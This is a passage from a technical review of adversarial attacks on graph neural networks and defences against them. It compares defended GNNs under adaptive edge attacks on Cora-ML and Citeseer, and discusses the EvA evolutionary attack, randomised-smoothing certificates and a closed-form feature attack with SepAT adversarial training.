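Attackers still mostly added edges, but deleting them was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median, which cannot restore a missing edge. The edges added in attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, and local attacks on Soft-Median showed the same tendency more weakly, presumably because the defence would have given an unusual neighbour little weight.

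Against attacks designed for them, most of the defences that did not fall below the GCN performed almost the same as it. Soft-Median and GRAND kept some of their advantage, though less than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML, so judging a defence on either graph alone can be misleading.

These rankings still compare upper bounds on robustness. Researchers have attacked the GCN for years, but before this study they had tested few defences with adaptive attacks. SVD filtering and Soft-Median were exceptions, tested by their own designers. The GCN's bound is therefore probably tighter than those of the defences. Where a defence does worse than the GCN, better attacks would more likely widen the gap than reverse it.

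### Filters and encoders under the same attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues show most of their results as curves. In their paper on RUNG, Hou and colleagues later gave exact figures for six of the seven defences, attacking each model directly with PGD. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under evasion attacks. Global budgets are shares of all edges, and local budgets are shares of the target's degree.

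| Model | Global, 0% | Global, 5% | Global, 20% | Global, 40% | Local, 20% | Local, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 85.0% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 48.4% | 40.7% | 2.7% |
| Jaccard filtering | 83.7% | 73.9% | 60.0% | 49.1% | 46.0% | 4.7% |
| GARNET | 84.0% | 76.5% | 66.4% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 42.7% |
| Pro-GNN | 85.6% | 76.5% | 63.0% | 51.3% | 47.3% | 4.0% |
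| GRAND | 86.1% | 76.2% | 61.6% | 51.9% | 47.3% | 7.3% |
| RGCN | 85.7% | 75.0% | 59.8% | 46.1% | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 74.6% | 63.1% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 14.0% |
| Soft-Median | 85.0% | 78.6% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% | 46.7% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 78.9% | 71.8% | 65.1% | 75.3% | 70.7% |

Jaccard filtering is slightly less accurate than no defence when the attacker changes 5% or 20% of the graph's edges. At 20%, Pro-GNN, GRAND, RGCN and GNNGuard range from 0.2 points below Jaccard filtering to 3.1 points above it, and all four are less accurate than an MLP. GNNGuard was the best defence on citation graphs in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, but here it still classifies only 14% of the targeted nodes correctly when the attacker can change as many edges as each target has.

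Soft-Median is the only learned defence from the 2022 study that clearly helps. It is more accurate than the MLP at a global budget of 20%, but at 40% the MLP is ahead by seven percentage points. Under local attacks, Soft-Median correctly classifies far more of the targeted nodes than the other four learned defences.

The table has no row for SVD filtering, which would come last based on the 2022 results. GARNET also starts from the graph's leading components, yet it does almost as well as Soft-Median. This does not establish that GARNET has fixed the weakness of SVD filtering. GARNET's nearest-neighbour step has no gradient, so the strength of the test depends on the substitute the attacker uses, and an attack aimed at its leading components might do more harm.

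Under heavy attack, RUNG is far more accurate than the other defences in the table, but it does not beat the MLP in the first row. It matches the MLP at a global budget of 40% and is about two points behind at a local budget of 100%, well within the spread between splits. RUNG improves on the MLP only at small and moderate budgets. At larger ones, it does better than Soft-Median and the other defences because it stops using the graph in time.

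### A collection of attacked graphs

Designing an adaptive attack takes work, and researchers who propose a defence have little incentive to break it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore released the graphs their attacks had produced, so that others could test new defences on them without designing their own attacks. They call this a unit test, after the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code.

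The idea depends on attacks transferring from one defence to another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack built for a defence hurt it most, but attacks built for other models were often nearly as effective, especially those built for Pro-GNN. For poisoning, graphs that had damaged RGCN or Pro-GNN made the strongest or almost the strongest pair.

A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but passing on all of them is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. For example, SVD filtering would partly pass if it were a new method and the collection lacked the graphs designed to break it.

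Researchers still use the collection. *GPromptShield* (2026) concerns attacks on graph prompt tuning, which adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task by learning a small addition to its input. It describes about 2,700 attacked versions of Cora-ML and Citeseer, covering five splits, poisoning and evasion, and budgets from 0% to 15%. All of them come from attacks on models available in 2022, so a defence with a new mechanism also needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

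### Searching without gradients

Much of the effort in 2022 went into repairing gradients, whereas *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) does not use them. Like GANI, its evolutionary attack uses a genetic algorithm, but it searches over lists of edge flips and keeps those that most lower the attacked model's accuracy. The attacker needs the model's predictions but not its parameters or design, so the search adapts to any defence without extra work.

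Gradients also don't capture how edge flips interact. Two flips that each look harmful can cancel out, and two that look useless can be harmful together. In attacks on single nodes of Cora-ML, PR-BCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

For global evasion, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. With a budget of 5%, it reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 53.0%. This budget counts only edges attached to the nodes under attack, a tenth of the graph, so it is not comparable with the 5% in the earlier tables. The choice of objective again mattered more than the search. A similar search that used cross-entropy instead of accuracy, and lacked EvA's improved way of making random changes, left the model at 78.9%. Changing only the objective to accuracy lowered this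 to 54.0%.

Several ordinary and defended models fell below an MLP in accuracy at an attack budget of about 5%. Soft-Median stayed above the MLP until about 20%, so it kept its advantage under an attack that its designers had not anticipated. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained models against EvA, the models became only slightly more robust.

### How much the attacker has to know

Ngo and colleagues did not focus on fully adaptive attacks because they assume that neither side knows the other's method. On this view, a defence that stops likely attacks is valuable even if a fully informed attacker could defeat it. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a defence works. A model that has survived a fully informed attacker is also less likely to have weaknesses that a less informed attacker could find.

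Keeping the defence secret protects Jaccard filtering very little, but it may help SVD filtering more. An attacker who only suspects a Jaccard filter can choose false neighbours that share a few words with the target, and these edges should damage an undefended GCN almost as much as edges chosen without that restriction. The attack on SVD filtering is much more specialised. It favours links to well-connected nodes, so an attacker who guessed the defence wrongly might waste part of the budget.

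Ngo and colleagues also report only marginal differences between PR-BCD computed on a fixed surrogate and PR-BCD computed on the defended model. The apparent conflict with the 2022 results may arise because running a gradient attack on the defended model is only the first step in adapting the attack. If a defence blocks gradients, such an attack can be little better than a transfer attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their attacks became weaker when they left out the adjustments for each defence.

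EvA complicates the dispute because it adapts to the defence without any knowledge of it. However, the attacker must run the model on a very large number of altered graphs, and must know the labels of the nodes under attack or be able to guess them well. An attacker can make that many queries to a service that doesn't limit them, but not to a model that its owner trains once and keeps private. In a poisoning attack, the attacker may get only one attempt.

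### What certificates can guarantee

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, so failed attacks cannot prove that a defence is safe, and a lower bound needs a certificate. Gosch and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy graphs. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes it as the main certification method for GNNs. If the majority is large enough, no attacker who adds at most $r_a$ edges and deletes at most $r_d$ can overturn it. Another approach divides the graph into fixed parts, so that an inserted node can change only one of the votes.

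The correct class may need a very large majority to withstand an attack. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and almost never adds one, and the attacker may delete three edges. The noise deletes all three in $0.4^3=6.4\%$ of the random versions of the graph. After the attack, nearly every version lacks those edges, so the vote depends on how the model behaves in that 6.4%. In the worst case, all the wrong votes came from those versions. The correct class then keeps its majority only if the wrong votes made up less than 3.2% of the original vote, so it needed about 96.8%.

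Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to attack a certificate with these settings, except that the noise also added each missing edge with probability 0.001, which hardly changes the threshold. They tested a GPRGNN with adversarial training on Cora-ML. With a budget of 5%, certified accuracy (the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified) fell below the accuracy of an MLP.

The votes stayed as accurate as before. The attacker only had to push majorities below the threshold, not reverse them, so a defender who checked accuracy on labelled nodes would not have noticed the attack. The certificate is still mathematically valid, but it applies to the graph the defender receives. If that graph has already been attacked, the certificate covers only three further deletions.

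The two kinds of bound are far apart. The certificates that Gosch and colleagues computed on Citeseer covered three added edges, and this one covers three deletions, whereas a global attack may change hundreds of edges. At budgets that large, the certificates do not show which defence is safer.

### A closed-form attack on features

The results so far are for attacks that change edges. Among the seven defences, only SVD filtering also tries to clean the features. In preliminary tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that it gave no considerable advantage over a GCN against feature changes, even when the attack was not designed for the filter. An MLP is no longer a safe baseline here, because it relies entirely on the features. The researchers suggest using label propagation instead, which spreads known labels along the edges and ignores the features.

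For feature attacks on a simplified GCN, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived the worst case exactly. They remove the ReLU, so that changing the features by $\Delta X$ shifts the scores of an $L$-layer model by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. The attacker wants the largest shift, measured by its leading singular value, subject to $\lVert\Delta X\rVert_F^2\le\gamma$. One optimal attack is

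$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\rVert}\;w_1^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $w_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $WW^\top$.

The averaging matrix $\hat{A}^L$ cannot stretch a vector, and $W$ can stretch one by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. The squared shift is therefore at most $\lambda_1\gamma$. The formula reaches this limit by combining the pattern across nodes that averaging preserves with the pattern across words that the weights amplify most.

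The attack thus separates into a part that depends only on the graph and a part that depends only on the weights. The graph part changes each node in proportion to the square root of its degree, with the node counted as its own neighbour. A paper with 15 other neighbours changes twice as much as one with three, because $\sqrt{16}$ is twice $\sqrt{4}$.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns how far the scores shift rather than how many labels are wrong, and it allows fractional changes to features that may be binary. It also does not cover edge attacks, so it does not explain the failures of Jaccard and SVD filtering or show how to fix them.

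The formula lets a defender find a strong feature attack with almost no computation. Mafi and colleagues used it in SepAT, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output when the features move along $\Delta X^*$ or in the opposite direction. They then attacked each trained model with the same formula.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
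|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

The gains on Cora and Citeseer are substantial, but the test uses the same attack that the training prepares for. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try adaptive attacks along other directions. In their simplified model, an attacker who replaces $w_1$ with the next eigenvector still achieves a squared shift of $\lambda_2\gamma$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue. If $\lambda_2$ is close to $\lambda_1$, switching direction reduces the shift only slightly.
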